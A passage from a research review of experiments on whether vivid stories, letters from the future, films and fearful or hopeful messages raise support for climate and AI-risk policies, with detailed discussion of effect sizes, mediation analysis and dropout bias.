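Empathy rose by about 0.4 standard deviations, which is a lot for a few minutes' reading. Policy support did not change, and the small rise in donations could easily be due to chance. For parents, getting the letter from their own child rather than a stranger made no clear difference on any of these measures.

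*Intertemporal Empathy Decline* presents evidence that people feel less empathy for future suffering than for the same suffering today, and suggests this is one reason they neglect future generations. The letters increased empathy for future suffering, at least for the moment, but support for the policies didn't rise. A lack of empathy was probably not the main thing limiting these parents' support.

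Most of the other feelings that might make a story persuasive barely changed. Average fear was 3.25 in the control group and 3.36 in both letter groups. The letters made people in 2050 seem only slightly less distant, if at all, and left parents no more certain about what climate change would bring. They also didn't help parents picture people in 2050 more vividly. Vividness ratings were 5.18 after the status reports, 5.18 after the stranger's letters and 5.10 after their child's. Perhaps a list of smog and wildfires is already vivid enough. The trial is a good test of a story that arouses empathy, but a weaker test of one that makes the future feel real.

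Motivation to act and fear were also the emotions most closely linked to policy support. Each extra point of motivation was associated with 0.57 points more support, and each extra point of fear with 0.25. These are only correlations, but a more frightening or rousing letter might have raised support more.

### The good future came to seem less likely

Parents who read the letters thought the good future was less likely than parents who read the status reports did, an effect that a campaigner would not want. The difference was about 0.2 standard deviations. Powdthavee and colleagues did not preregister this analysis, so it needs repeating, but chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large.

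One possible reason is the plot. In the good letters, governments around the world agree to act and cut their military budgets to pay for new forests, while the bad letters require only that industry lobbyists win. The status reports list the results and leave out most of the politics, so their readers had less reason to think about how hard those results would be to achieve. Another possible reason, that every extra detail gives readers something else to doubt, seems to fit less well because it would apply equally to the bad letters. Parents found the bad future slightly more likely after reading those, though the increase was within the range of chance.

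If that is right, stories about AI could have the same problem. A writer who wants readers to support a treaty may show one being signed in time, but a detailed account of rival governments giving up a powerful technology could remind readers how rarely that happens. On Witte's model, this would lower readers' sense of efficacy and make them less likely to act. But the likelihood question measures efficacy only roughly, because a parent could think the policies would work and still doubt that most of the public would ever support them.

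### Did a hidden harm cancel the benefit of empathy?

Powdthavee and colleagues also ran a mediation analysis, and it seems to offer a neat explanation for the flat result on policy support. Parents with more empathy supported the policies more, by 0.52 points for each point of empathy. The stranger's letters raised empathy by 0.63 points, so the estimated effect through empathy is

0.63 × 0.52 ≈ +0.33 points.

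The model also estimates a direct association of −0.31 points, which is the difference in support between the two groups when empathy, distance and vividness are held constant. The two figures add up to +0.02, close to the −0.01 that the trial found. For the child's letters, the corresponding figures are +0.28 and −0.31.

It is tempting to conclude that the letters did some good through empathy and some harm in another way, and that a better letter could keep the good and lose the harm. But in a model like this one, the direct association is simply what remains:

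direct association = total effect − effect through the mediators.

The letters raised empathy, but their total effect was about zero. If empathetic parents tend to favour climate policy, whatever the reason, the direct association must be negative unless the other mediators offset it. The −0.31 is therefore not separate evidence that the letters did harm.

Simonsohn (2022), in *Mediation Analysis is Counterintuitively Invalid*, uses two students, Alexa and Siri, to explain the underlying problem. Alexa's class has weekly quizzes, which encourage students to study, and Siri's does not. If both studied for the same number of hours, Siri is likely to do better in the exam, because someone who studies that much without quizzes probably loves maths. Among students who study equally, quizzes therefore look harmful even when they help.

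The same thing can happen with two parents who both rate their empathy at 6, one after reading a moving letter and the other after reading a list of bullet points. The second parent reached 6 with less prompting, so she probably cared more about future generations to begin with, and probably supported climate policy more too. Comparing the two would therefore understate the letter's effect on policy support.

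Even if politics alone explained the link between empathy and policy support, and the letters changed nobody's politics, the analysis would still show an effect of about +0.33 points through empathy and a direct effect of about −0.33, almost exactly the published pattern. Powdthavee and colleagues say they interpret these results cautiously. Randomly assigning people to feel more or less empathy would help, but *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* (2010) argues that even experiments can't remove every threat to conclusions about mediation.

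The letters may still have done some hidden harm, and one obvious candidate is the fall in the perceived likelihood of the good future. In another of the trial's models, each additional point of perceived likelihood was associated with 0.25 points more policy support. Multiplying that by the fall of 0.42 gives a loss of about 0.1 points, only a third of the amount needed to cancel the supposed benefit of empathy. This estimate has the same weakness as the others, because hopeful parents may differ from gloomy ones in many other ways.

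### What the null results rule out

The null result for policy support is informative because the interval for the stranger's letters makes a gain of more than 0.18 points, or about 0.11 standard deviations, implausible. In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that persuaders face, such as whether to tell a story. The typical average difference between two options was a correlation of about 0.10, or 0.2 standard deviations. The letters trial would probably have detected a difference of that size. O'Keefe and Hoeken also found that the option that works better on average can do worse in a particular case, so the result for these letters may not hold for other stories.

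High initial support doesn't explain the result either. The control group's average was 5.78 out of 7, which left limited room for a rise, but parents also rated eight policies separately, and some were much less popular. Raising income tax scored 4.14 in the control group. The letters changed that score by 0.13 and 0.16 points, and the intervals for all eight policies included zero.

The null result applies only to the comparison between the letters and the factual status reports. The reports also described a ruined 2050 and may have raised support as much as the letters did. The trial had no control group that read neither message, and participants didn't rate the policies before reading, so it can't show whether either kind of message raised support.

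The donation result is much less certain. The share who gave was 46.4% in the control group and about half in each letter group, and the intervals include true rises of 9 or 10 points. Combining the two letter groups gives a rise of 3.9 points, with an interval from about −1 to 9. If the true rise is 4 points, one extra parent donates for every 25 who read a letter. An experiment would need about 2,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size, several times as many as this one had.

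Even so, the amounts are tiny. A rise of 4 points in 50-cent donations adds two cents per reader, and a rise of 10 points adds five. Few people oppose tree planting, so a small increase in gifts to it would be weak evidence that the same letters could get anyone to campaign for an income tax or a treaty on AI.

### Unequal groups

A more serious concern is that Powdthavee and colleagues analysed only parents who had opened both futures. That left about 660 in the control group, 515 in the group with the stranger's letters and 480 in the group with their child's. If each parent had had an equal chance of being assigned to each group and nobody had dropped out, sizes this unequal would occur less than once in ten million trials.

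The unequal group sizes may be deliberate, since researchers sometimes make the control group larger, and a 40:30:30 split would produce almost exactly these numbers. But if the groups began equal, the letter groups lost at least 22% and 27% of their members. The letters are much longer than the bullet points, and a parent who dislikes climate campaigns might well have quit after the first letter.

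Zhou and Fishbach (2016) found in *The pitfall of experimenting on the web* that dropout rates in online experiments often differ between groups. In one of their examples, described in Pacific Standard's *Thinking About Eyeliner Makes You Weigh Less*, 36% of the people who had to justify their views on gun control quit, against none of the control group. Most of those who quit opposed gun control, so writing a justification seemed to increase support for it even if nobody changed their mind.

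Removing people for what they did after random assignment can undo the randomisation, because the remaining groups may no longer be comparable. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, show that the resulting bias can have any size and direction. They also found this or a related practice in 35 of 75 experimental articles in three leading political science journals, so the letters trial is not unusual in this respect.

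The groups look similar on the traits that Powdthavee and colleagues recorded. Strong Republicans made up 13.9% of the control group and about 11% of each letter group. A gap of that size could be due to sceptics dropping out, but it could also be due to chance. Parents in the group with the stranger's letters were about a year older than the others. The groups may still differ in traits that nobody measured, such as patience or interest in the climate.

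Dropout probably doesn't explain the empathy result. To account for all of the stranger's effect, the missing 22% would have had to rate their empathy at about 3.1 on average, compared with 5.28 in the control group. The effect on policy support is harder to judge. Parents who stayed in the letter groups were no more supportive than the control group. If sceptics dropped out, their absence would have raised the average, so the letters may have slightly reduced support, but the letters may have increased it if enthusiasts dropped out. A safer analysis would include everyone the researchers assigned to a group, whether or not they opened both texts.

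### Would different letters have worked?

A good novelist, or a newer model than GPT-4, might have written more persuasive letters. In *I, ChatGPT*, Appel, Malecki and colleagues (2025) gave the same story prompts to 100 students and to ChatGPT, using the older GPT-3.5 model, then asked 380 people to read the results. Readers found the AI stories as novel and entertaining as the students' stories but less absorbing, apparently because the AI used fewer personal pronouns. That is unlikely to be a problem in letters full of "I" and "you". In *Can AI tell good stories?*, Chu and Liu (2024) found that GPT-4's stories were often as absorbing and persuasive as human ones.

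Readers' beliefs about the author may matter more than who the author is. Chu and Liu also switched the labels on some stories, and readers disliked the ones they thought AI had written, according to the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI*. Appel and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which an AI label made people less absorbed in stories set in the present but had less effect on science fiction, which a letter from 2050 more closely resembles.

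Labels seem to matter less for arguments. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments for little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Support rose by almost 10 points on a 100-point scale. The rise did not differ significantly between people told that an AI wrote the message, people told that a human expert did, and people told nothing about the author. Every group read a message, so some of the rise may come from asking people the same question twice. Gallegos and colleagues expect AI authorship to be a bigger handicap for personal, human-sounding appeals, and a letter from one's own child is a very personal appeal. Powdthavee and colleagues did not measure whether parents found the letters authentic.

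However, a story written by people had similar results. For *Promoting Pro-environmental Beliefs and Behaviour*, Muradova and Beauvais (2025) wrote a text-based game in which players live as their future selves about a century from now. Players make choices during fires, floods, droughts, coastal erosion and food shortages, and start again in another region when the game ends. The study included 1,738 people in Britain and 1,290 in the United States, and the control group played a fantasy game about a hero fighting winged beasts.

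The climate game made people more empathetic, but also sadder and more hopeless. It had little effect on their beliefs about climate change, their policy support or their willingness to sign a petition, although British players became more willing to discuss the subject. The game took 17 to 20 minutes, longer than most parents spent on the entire letters survey. Its effects should also have been easier to detect, because the comparison group played a fantasy game unrelated to the climate, though most players in both groups had first read half a page about extreme weather. A mediation analysis suggested that empathy made players less willing to sign the petition, whereas in the letters trial more empathetic parents were more likely to donate. Signing and donating are different acts, but the petition result is discouraging for anyone planning a campaign around empathy.

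Both experiments tested a single sitting. People who see a film may talk about it for weeks and come across the same idea again in the news, and neither experiment can show how that would affect them.

The letters trial can't show how parents would have reacted to a catastrophe alone, because everyone also read about a rescue. Powdthavee and colleagues suspect that presenting the two futures together made the good one seem less achievable. That concern applies more to *AI 2027*, which has two endings, than to a story like *Slaughterbots*. The climate game contained only disasters and still didn't raise policy support, so leaving out the rescue is probably not enough to raise it. Giving people more to do might help, since people in another experiment who wrote their own letter to the future became more willing to donate.

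## Climate trials that measured donations and effort

The letters trial and the climate game each tested one set of stories, so their weak results could be due to those particular stories. Other climate researchers have compared many messages at once in much larger samples, then let participants contribute real effort or money. Most of these messages have no characters or plot, but they use features that are supposed to make stories persuasive, such as closeness, fear and a bond with future people. One team also tested a short fictional film, and people who watched it gave more to lobbying groups.

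### Eleven exercises in 63 countries

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest of these experiments, a megastudy that tested 11 short exercises against a shared control group. The 59,440 participants, from 63 countries, either did one of the exercises, which behavioural scientists had suggested, or read a passage from *Great Expectations*. They then rated their belief in climate change and their support for nine climate policies from 0 to 100. They also said whether they would share a post about cutting emissions by eating less meat and dairy, and could do some dull work to get trees planted.

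Three of the exercises most resemble vivid stories. In one, meant to make climate change feel nearer, participants read about recent disasters in their own region and wrote about how similar disasters would affect their family and community. In another, participants wrote a letter to a small child, who would read it as an adult in about 2055, describing what they had done and hoped to do to leave a habitable planet. In the third, participants read a deliberately gloomy text, with pictures, about the "terrors" that could come within a young adult's lifetime.

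The table shows the most effective exercise for each outcome. Each interval has a 94% chance of containing the true effect, if the statistical model is right.

| Outcome | Most effective exercise | Effect | 94% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making it feel nearer | +2.3 points | 1.6 to 2.9 |
| Policy support | Writing to a child | +2.6 points | 2.0 to 3.2 |
| Willingness to share a post | Gloomy text | +12.1% | 9.8 to 14.6 |
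| Trees planted | None | – | – |

Only the effect on sharing was more than small, and agreeing to share a post takes very little effort. Belief had limited room to rise because it already averaged 85.7 out of 100. The exercises raised belief most among people who were unsure, but they raised policy support mainly among people who already believed. Writing to a child, however, raised policy support at almost every level of belief. The gloomy text lowered policy support among people whose initial belief was low or moderate. If people respond similarly to stories about AI, a frightening one could lower policy support among the doubters its author most wants to reach.

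### A task that no exercise improved

In the tree-planting task, participants searched pages of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for one tree for each page completed, up to eight, and participants could stop at any time. The task costs participants no money, but it is tedious, so it tests commitment better than a rating scale does.

No exercise made people finish more pages than the control group, and four seem to have made them finish fewer, including all three described above. The gloomy text got the most people to share a post but was among the least effective at getting them to plant trees. Gloom may not be the reason, because writing to a child also reduced tree planting.

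A more likely explanation is time. The exercises that reduced tree planting also took the longest, and someone who has set aside fifteen minutes for a survey may not want to search for numbers after spending five minutes on a letter. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time each exercise took, five exercises seemed to increase tree planting, though some negative effects remained. These adjusted results are shaky because the time participants spent was determined after random assignment, and Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres showed how adjusting for such variables can bias an experiment.

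Vlasceanu and colleagues also suggest that people who have just read how bad things are may decide that planting eight trees is pointless. Another possibility is that people who had supported a policy or agreed to share a post felt they had already done enough. The researchers doubt this, because participants who did more of one thing also tended to do more of the other. But that pattern doesn't rule this out, since motivated people would probably do more of everything anyway.

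The task also limited how much any exercise could increase effort, because 53% of participants in the control group already finished all eight pages. Academics and members of the public tried to forecast the results, but neither group accurately predicted the effects on tree planting.

Belief and policy support were high in every country, but willingness to share the post ranged from 17.6% in Latvia to 93.3% in Kenya. The effects of the exercises also seemed to vary. Telling people that scientists agree about climate change raised policy support by 9% in Romania and lowered it by 5% in Canada. An appeal to national loyalty increased tree planting by 35% in the Gambia and reduced it by 24% among wealthy Japanese participants.

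Much of this variation is probably noise. The Romanian sample had 411 people, or about 34 in each of the 12 groups. With 11 exercises, four outcomes and 63 countries, there are 2,772 national effects, and some will be large by chance. The best exercises had stronger effects on belief and policy support in the United States and similar countries than in the world as a whole. This difference is more informative because most of the other evidence on this subject is American or British.

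### The same people, clicking boxes

Cutler and colleagues gave some of the same participants, in six countries, a second task straight afterwards, and some of the exercises that had reduced tree planting seemed to help in this one. In each ten-second round, people could rest and earn a small donation, or click on boxes and earn a larger one. They had to click at between 50% and 95% of the fastest pace they had managed beforehand. In half the rounds the money went to a charity that cuts carbon emissions, and in the other half to one that feeds people at risk of starvation.

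People in the control group were slightly more willing to work for the food charity than for the climate charity. Three exercises removed this preference. Making climate change feel nearer raised the share of rounds in which people worked for the climate charity, relative to the food charity, by 3.6 percentage points. The gloomy text raised it by 3.1 points, and a message that presented climate action as patriotic raised it by 2.8.

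The design of the clicking task explains part of the conflict with the tree results. Resting and working took the same time, so nobody could finish the survey sooner by refusing to work. Only 27% of people reached the maximum score in the clicking task, compared with 61% of the same people in the tree task. The clicking scores also compare work for two charities, so someone who worked less for the hunger charity after reading about the climate, but no harder for the climate charity, would still count as a success.

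The sample may also explain the difference between the two tasks. Cutler and colleagues analysed 3,055 of the 5,866 eligible people who reached the clicking task, leaving out those who misunderstood the instructions or missed more than a fifth of the rounds. They had preregistered these rules, but they found signs that such exclusions could account for the difference. An exercise may work only on people who pay attention, or the exclusions may have made the groups less comparable.

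Of the 11 exercises Cutler and colleagues tested, the evidence is strongest for making climate change feel nearer. The result was especially clear in a statistical model of how much having to work for a donation reduced its value to each person. Even so, the effect was less than one extra round of work in 12. The results for the gloomy and patriotic messages were close to the usual threshold for significance, and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests.

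### Imagining a bad future

*Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 interventions and reported more encouraging results, but it measured intentions. Its 7,624 participants, Americans who already believed in climate change, rated how much more or less they meant to do 12 things, from eating vegan meals to volunteering.

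Four of the interventions resemble stories about the future. Participants imagined and wrote about themselves or a fictional character in either a bad future that people could have prevented or a good one that climate action had brought about. Imagining oneself in the bad future raised intentions more than any other intervention in the experiment, and writing to a child came a close second. Imagining a character in the bad future raised intentions by less, and neither of the good futures clearly raised them.

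This result is encouraging for makers of films like *Slaughterbots*, but the participants made up much of the story themselves, and watching a stranger's disaster is different from picturing one's own. Imagining the disaster made people more afraid, angrier and more aware of the risk. It did not make climate change feel closer, which is another reason to doubt that distance is the main obstacle.

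These results are compatible with the tree-planting results. An American who accepts climate science can finish an exercise intending to drive less next year and still not feel like searching for numbers now. The control group in the intentions study did no exercise, so some of the rise may come just from spending a few minutes thinking about the climate. Sinclair and colleagues also gave people links to real petitions, which could have shown whether intentions led to action, but a programming error lost some of the click data.

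### Writing a letter and receiving one

Writing to a child raised policy support in the megastudy, while receiving letters from 2050 had no detectable effect on it in the trial by Powdthavee and colleagues. The two findings are closer than they sound. The letters trial used a scale from 1 to 7, which spans six points, so the megastudy's gain of 2.6 points out of 100 would be

2.6 ÷ 100 × 6 ≈ 0.16 points.

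An effect of that size is within the interval for the stranger's letters and just outside the interval for letters from the parent's own child. The comparison groups also differed, since letter writers were compared with people who read Dickens, and recipients with people who read a factual report about the same future.

Still, there are reasons to expect writing a letter to work better than receiving one. The writer, unlike the recipient, has to think of things they have done for the climate and say how they want to be remembered, which comes close to making a promise. They also supply their own reasons, which they probably find more convincing than a stranger's. In the experiment by Sinclair and colleagues, writing to a child made people more hopeful, more determined and more confident that they could act. However, none of these experiments randomly assigned some people to write a letter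 and others to receive one, so this explanation is untested.

Even if writing is better, it may be of limited use to a campaign. Paid survey participants will write a hundred words to a child in 2055 when asked, but many people who would watch an eight-minute film about killer drones wouldn't write that message.

### Interventions that increased advocacy

Planting trees and eating less meat are private acts, and people who want a law passed need political ones. Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026), in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, tested 17 interventions on 31,324 Americans and measured three kinds of advocacy:

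- Public advocacy included signing up for newsletters, sharing a video, and committing to talk about the climate and join marches.
- Political advocacy included signing a petition, writing to a representative and committing to support candidates who would act on climate change.
- Financial advocacy meant donating to an environmental organisation and committing to leave a bank that funds fossil fuels.

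They put every answer on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged the answers within each kind of advocacy. The control group watched a video about tying knots. The table shows the most effective intervention for each kind, and for the two acts with real consequences. The figures for letters are calculated from the published odds ratio.

| Outcome | Most effective intervention | Gain over control | 95% interval |
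|---|---|---|---|
| Public advocacy | Successful campaigns and the joy of joining in | 10 points | 8 to 12 |
| Political advocacy | Successful campaigns and the joy of joining in | 6 points | 4 to 8 |
| Financial advocacy | Keeping American nature pure | 6 points | 4 to 9 |
| Wrote to a representative | Climate action as patriotism | 6 points | 3 to 9 |
| Donation, out of $10 | Keeping American nature pure | $0.70 | $0.40 to $1.00 |

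The intervention that did best on public and political advocacy told participants about successful campaigns. For example, it credited the Sunrise Movement, a group of young climate activists, with helping to bring about the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in American history. It also told participants that taking action would make them happier and connect them with others, then asked them to write about such experiences. The appeal to purity described the country's natural wonders as sacred and threatened by pollution. It also raised financial advocacy among Republicans, on whom most of the other interventions had little effect.

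The averages for public and political advocacy rely partly on promises and self-reports. In the control group, 65% committed to attending climate marches, but probably far fewer would have turned up. The last two rows of the table are better evidence. Goldwert and colleagues forwarded the letters to participants' representatives, and the patriotic message raised the share who wrote one from 41% to about 47%. They also carried out the donation choices of 100 randomly chosen participants. These analyses were exploratory, but they show that a message of about five minutes can produce some real advocacy.

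Nobody knows how long the effects last. Goldwert and colleagues invited participants back two weeks later and found no differences between the groups, but only about a quarter returned, too few to tell whether the effects had faded.

Writing to a child increased financial advocacy but not political advocacy, so an exercise that raises agreement with climate policies doesn't necessarily get people to campaign for them. Another intervention used short emotional stories, including one about two people whose protest outside a town hall leads to a ban on dirty stove fuel. This intervention didn't come first on any outcome, so a story about successful protest doesn't guarantee a large effect.

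### A film in which a march wins a law

In *The narrative of policy change*, Page, Ruebeck and Walsh (2023) tested a longer story of this kind and had more success. Their five-minute animated film is about Annie, a young woman whose dog, Gilbert, dies in a heatwave. She is angry and has no hope that the government will act, until an elderly man organising a climate march persuades her that people in a democracy can demand change. Annie recruits marchers, thousands march for Gilbert, and national television airs her interview. The march and protests elsewhere force the government to pass a climate law. The three economists wrote the script, and the film cost about $11,000.

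They ran the experiment in the months after Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act. They screened 13,361 people with a short survey and invited those who accepted that humans cause climate change and didn't know the government had made substantial progress that year. The final sample had 5,879 people. A third watched a video about climate targets that left out the new law, a third watched a video explaining the law, and a third watched the video explaining the law followed by Annie's story.

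Comparing the last two groups shows what the story added to the facts. Half of those who didn't see the film spent five minutes answering other questions so the researchers could account for the survey's length.

| Outcome | Control group | Effect of the film |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that government responds to citizens | – | +0.51 standard deviations |
| Worry about climate change | – | +0.09 standard deviations |
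| Donation to a climate lobbying group, out of $80 | $14.94 | +$2.88 (19%) |
| Clicked on a map of climate marches | about 8% | +4.3 points (54%) |
| Clicked through to email Congress | 15% | None detected (−2.3 to 2.3 points) |

Learning about the real law had a much smaller effect than the invented story did. It raised belief in citizens' influence by only 0.07 standard deviations, had no effect on action, and made people slightly less keen for the government to do more.

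Viewers agreed much more strongly that citizens matter, a large effect for five minutes of animation, but the effect looked smaller when people had to give a number. Page and colleagues asked how much more likely Congress would be to pass a climate bill if 10% of Americans contacted their representatives instead of 2%. The average answer was about 9 percentage points in the control group and 0.9 points higher among people who saw the film.

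The donations were real, but participants had very little money at stake. The researchers paid the $80 to one participant chosen at random, so each person had a roughly one in 6,000 chance of having to honour their choice. Promising an extra $2.88 therefore cost a participant about a twentieth of a cent on average. The march result is also limited, because clicking on a map takes far less effort than marching, and Page and colleagues added this measure halfway through the study as a secondary outcome. Still, the 8% who clicked in the control group are probably a better guide to interest in marching than the 65% who committed to it in the advocacy megastudy.

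Viewers may have copied what Annie did, since the film shows a march and nobody in it emails Congress, but the result for emails is too imprecise to fully support this explanation. The interval includes a rise of 2.3 points, which would be 15% of the control group's rate, a relative increase not much smaller than the one in donations. It excludes any rise close to the 54% increase in clicks on the map.

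### The disguised follow-up

People who have just watched a film about the power of protest can guess what the researchers hope to find, and some will answer accordingly. To avoid this, Page and colleagues invited all participants to another survey one to four days later. They advertised it from a different researcher's account as a study of political activity in general. Of those who had finished the main survey, 85% took part, and none said they had noticed a connection between the two.

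The film's viewers still believed more strongly in citizens' influence than the control group did, by 0.2 standard deviations. That is less than half the original effect, but the questions were different, so the comparison doesn't show exactly how much the effect had faded. Participants also divided $100 between themselves and several lobbying groups, again with one real winner. Viewers gave the climate group $1.41 more than the control group's average of $8.55, a rise of 16%. These results are good evidence that viewers weren't just giving polite answers.

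Viewers also gave more to the other groups, which lobbied on abortion access, gun control and free-market policy, though only the free-market group's increase was statistically significant. In total they gave $3.02 more, about twice the increase for climate alone. Perhaps the film made political campaigning in general seem worthwhile. But viewers were no more likely than others to download a guide to contacting legislators, even though they rated contacting politicians as somewhat more effective.

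The sample limits what a campaigner can conclude. All participants accepted that humans cause climate change, and 85% rated their worry at 5 or more on a seven-point scale. About 59% were Democrats and only 9% were Republicans. At the start, only 18% agreed even somewhat that the government responds when groups of citizens push for policies on issues like climate change. The film was therefore tested on its ideal audience, people who were worried but thought protest was useless, and it may do nothing for people who doubt the danger.

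Many people already say they want rules on AI, so a film like this could find a similar audience. But Annie's story also benefited from a real law that viewers had learned about minutes earlier. A film about a treaty to stop superhuman AI would have no comparable success to show.

### Comparing the film with the letters

The film shows how an ordinary person helps to get a law passed. The letters from 2050 mainly describe life after the decision, and governments and lobbyists do most of the deciding. This difference could explain their results. The film made citizens seem more powerful, while the letters made the good future seem less likely.

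However, the film and the letters had similar estimated effects on donations. The film raised the share of people who donated by 5 percentage points. The letters raised it by an estimated 3.9 points, which could be due to chance. The film's effect is statistically clear partly because its experiment had several times as many people, so the difference in statistical significance is not good evidence that only the film increased donations.

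The film may have increased support for government action more than the stranger's letters did. It raised the wish for more federal action on climate change by 0.16 standard deviations, whereas the interval for the letters makes any gain in policy support above about 0.11 implausible. But the policy questions differed, as did much else about the studies. The film is set in the recent past instead of 2050, has music and pictures, and was shown to worried people instead of parents in general. Its viewers could give to lobbying groups, while the parents could give only to a tree-planting charity. Page and colleagues didn't test a version in which the march failed, or one in which Gilbert died and nobody marched, so they can't show that the victory caused the film's effect.

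*Stories of intentional action mobilise climate policy support and action intentions* reports a British experiment that isolated the effect of a character's motive. The 903 adults read short fiction about everyday green behaviour. When the main character acted for the sake of the environment, readers became more supportive of climate policies and more willing to act than when the character wanted status or better health. Readers identified more with the environmentalist, which partly explained the effect. Fiction can therefore raise policy support, at least when it offers someone to identify with, but the experiment measured only intentions to act.

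### Does efficacy turn emotion into action?

According to Witte's model of fear appeals, emotion leads to action when people believe that the action will work. The film's results fit this model well. Viewers felt much more motivated and more hopeful, but also sadder and angrier. When Page and colleagues controlled for either efficacy or motivation, the film's estimated effect on action shrank, and it shrank most when they controlled for both. News of the real law made people happier and more peaceful, and they took no action. But Page and colleagues did not randomly assign efficacy or motivation, so this mediation analysis has the same weakness as the one in the letters trial.

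Goldwert and colleagues ran follow-up experiments to test the parts of their most successful intervention. Beliefs about efficacy seemed to account for most of its effect, but combining them with the promise of good feelings worked better than using either alone. The kind of emotion may also matter. Another of their interventions paired frightening facts about the climate with possible solutions, roughly as Witte's model recommends, and was less effective than the one that promised good feelings.

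The results of Sinclair and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the others. Telling people how much carbon various actions save convinced them that those actions have more impact, but did not make them intend to do more. Imagining a personal disaster raised intentions the most, without making the actions seem more effective. So in that experiment, strengthening people's belief that an action works was neither enough to raise their intentions nor necessary for raising them.

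These findings may differ because the researchers measured different beliefs. Knowing how much carbon a vegan meal saves is different from thinking that a government will listen, and a table of emissions is unlikely to stir anyone. The imagined disaster was also preventable, which hints at a remedy. But this explanation comes after the fact, and the disaster exercise may only have raised intentions that few people would act on.

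These trials offer a modest lesson for someone writing about an AI catastrophe. Frightening people can make them share a post or intend to act, but the clearest gains in advocacy came from showing them people like themselves winning something. The action a film asks for may also need to resemble what viewers have just watched. For example, a film that ends with a march might get many viewers to march but very few to write to Congress.

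## Experiments that varied the emotion in AI risk messages

Most experiments on AI risk messages are smaller than the climate trials, and very few gave participants a chance to act afterwards. Vivid or frightening messages usually made participants more concerned. Some also raised support for regulation, but not clearly more than hopeful or explanatory messages did. In the largest experiment, which was about jobs, far more people agreed to sign a petition than went on to sign it.

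### A victim or a statistic

*If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, by Tabi Ward and colleagues (2024), was an early test of whether the identifiable victim effect extends to AI risks. The researchers wrote short stories about four risks: biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. One version of each story described a single victim, and the other gave statistics on the scale of the problem. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, read one story each and rated their concern about AI risks before and after.

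Concern rose after both kinds of story, but more after those about a victim. Participants also rated those stories as more vivid, and in a mediation analysis vividness explained the difference in concern. This fits the theory, but participants might also have rated a story as more vivid because it alarmed them.

Ward and colleagues report that the difference was significant but not how large it was. If about 900 people read each kind of story, a difference of less than 0.1 standard deviations could have been significant. They also measured only concern. Their result is therefore compatible with the large replication of the Rokia experiment, which found no effect on hypothetical donations. A named victim could make people slightly more worried without making them more generous.

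The most compelling story, about a victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, was also the only one set in a hypothetical future. The others came from news reports. This is a little surprising, because headline experiments at the University of Zurich found that people worry much more about AI's present risks than about a future catastrophe. The result suggests that an invented victim can be as alarming as a real one. However, a nerve agent is more obviously deadly than a deepfake, so the weapon may have mattered more than the future setting. The story is also about people misusing AI, which is easier to picture than an AI that escapes human control.

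Ward and colleagues advise campaigners to replace abstract thought experiments, such as asking an AI to copy a strawberry cell by cell, with scenes that are easier to imagine. Their example is AI systems that earn money and rent more computers until there are billions of these systems. They did not test either kind of message. One reader replied that the strawberry example was meant to explain a technical problem, and that raising concern is a poor goal unless people also understand something true.

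### Fear, hope and a mixture of the two

Ward's team compared two ways of describing a harm, while Johanna Roniger's master's dissertation at Oxford (2023) varied the emotional tone of an argument. Roniger also asked about policy, which makes this early study more useful for judging political effects. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three explained that AI was advancing quickly and could cause a catastrophe, because bad people used it or because it got out of control. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

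| Outcome | Most effective article | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | Fearful | Mixed came second, hopeful third |
| Support for a federal AI regulator | Hopeful | All three beat the control group, with no significant differences between them |
| Support for a six-month pause in some AI development | Fearful | Feeling hopeful went with less support |
| Intention to read or talk about the risks | Fearful and hopeful | The effects were small |

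The fearful article had its clearest effect on how many people chose the highest and lowest ratings. Among those who read it, 9% rated the existential risk from AI 7 out of 7, compared with 2% of the control group. The share who gave the lowest rating was a third of the control group's.

People who felt more fear supported regulation more, yet the hopeful article produced at least as much support for regulation as the fearful one. Readers of the hopeful article had more faith that regulation would work and found the article more credible, and Roniger's analysis suggests that these beliefs made up for their lower fear. The fearful article may have gained some support by frightening people and lost some by seeming less believable.

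The role of faith in regulation fits Witte's model. But the model also implies that the mixed article, which frightened readers and then offered a solution, should have done best, and it didn't on any of these outcomes. The fearful article also didn't backfire on average. Readers found it less credible, which weakened its effect on perceived risk, but that effect was still the largest of the three.

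The best tone for a campaigner may depend on the policy. An article about promising safety work gives readers reason to think that a regulator could succeed, but also that a pause is unnecessary. Someone who wants a new agency might therefore choose a hopeful message, while Yudkowsky and Soares, who want development to stop, might do better with a frightening one. The evidence for this is suggestive at most. With about 300 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.23 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed a real difference in how the articles affected support for regulation.

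The experiment also used only one article of each kind. A commenter pointed out to Roniger that something other than emotion could have caused the differences, and the hopeful article did differ in its facts as well as its mood. Roniger asked readers to interpret the results with caution, having tested too many things without firm hypotheses and struggled to choose the right statistical analyses. None of the articles was a story, so the experiment didn't test the effect of a plot and characters.

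People's attitudes have probably changed since these two studies. In a 2023 survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, 72% of American adults said they worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. Many of them could have learned something new from a frightening article, which would be less likely now.

### Does a story beat an explanation?

In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson compared a story in which humanity gradually loses control of AI with three other texts. One reported that experts are worried, another explained how an AI might pursue its goals too literally, and the third compared humans facing a superintelligence to an eight-year-old who has to run a business. Each of the 100 participants read one text and rated how it had changed their concern and their support for regulation, from −1 (less) to 3 (much more).

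| Text | Average reading and answering time | Change in concern | Change in support for regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
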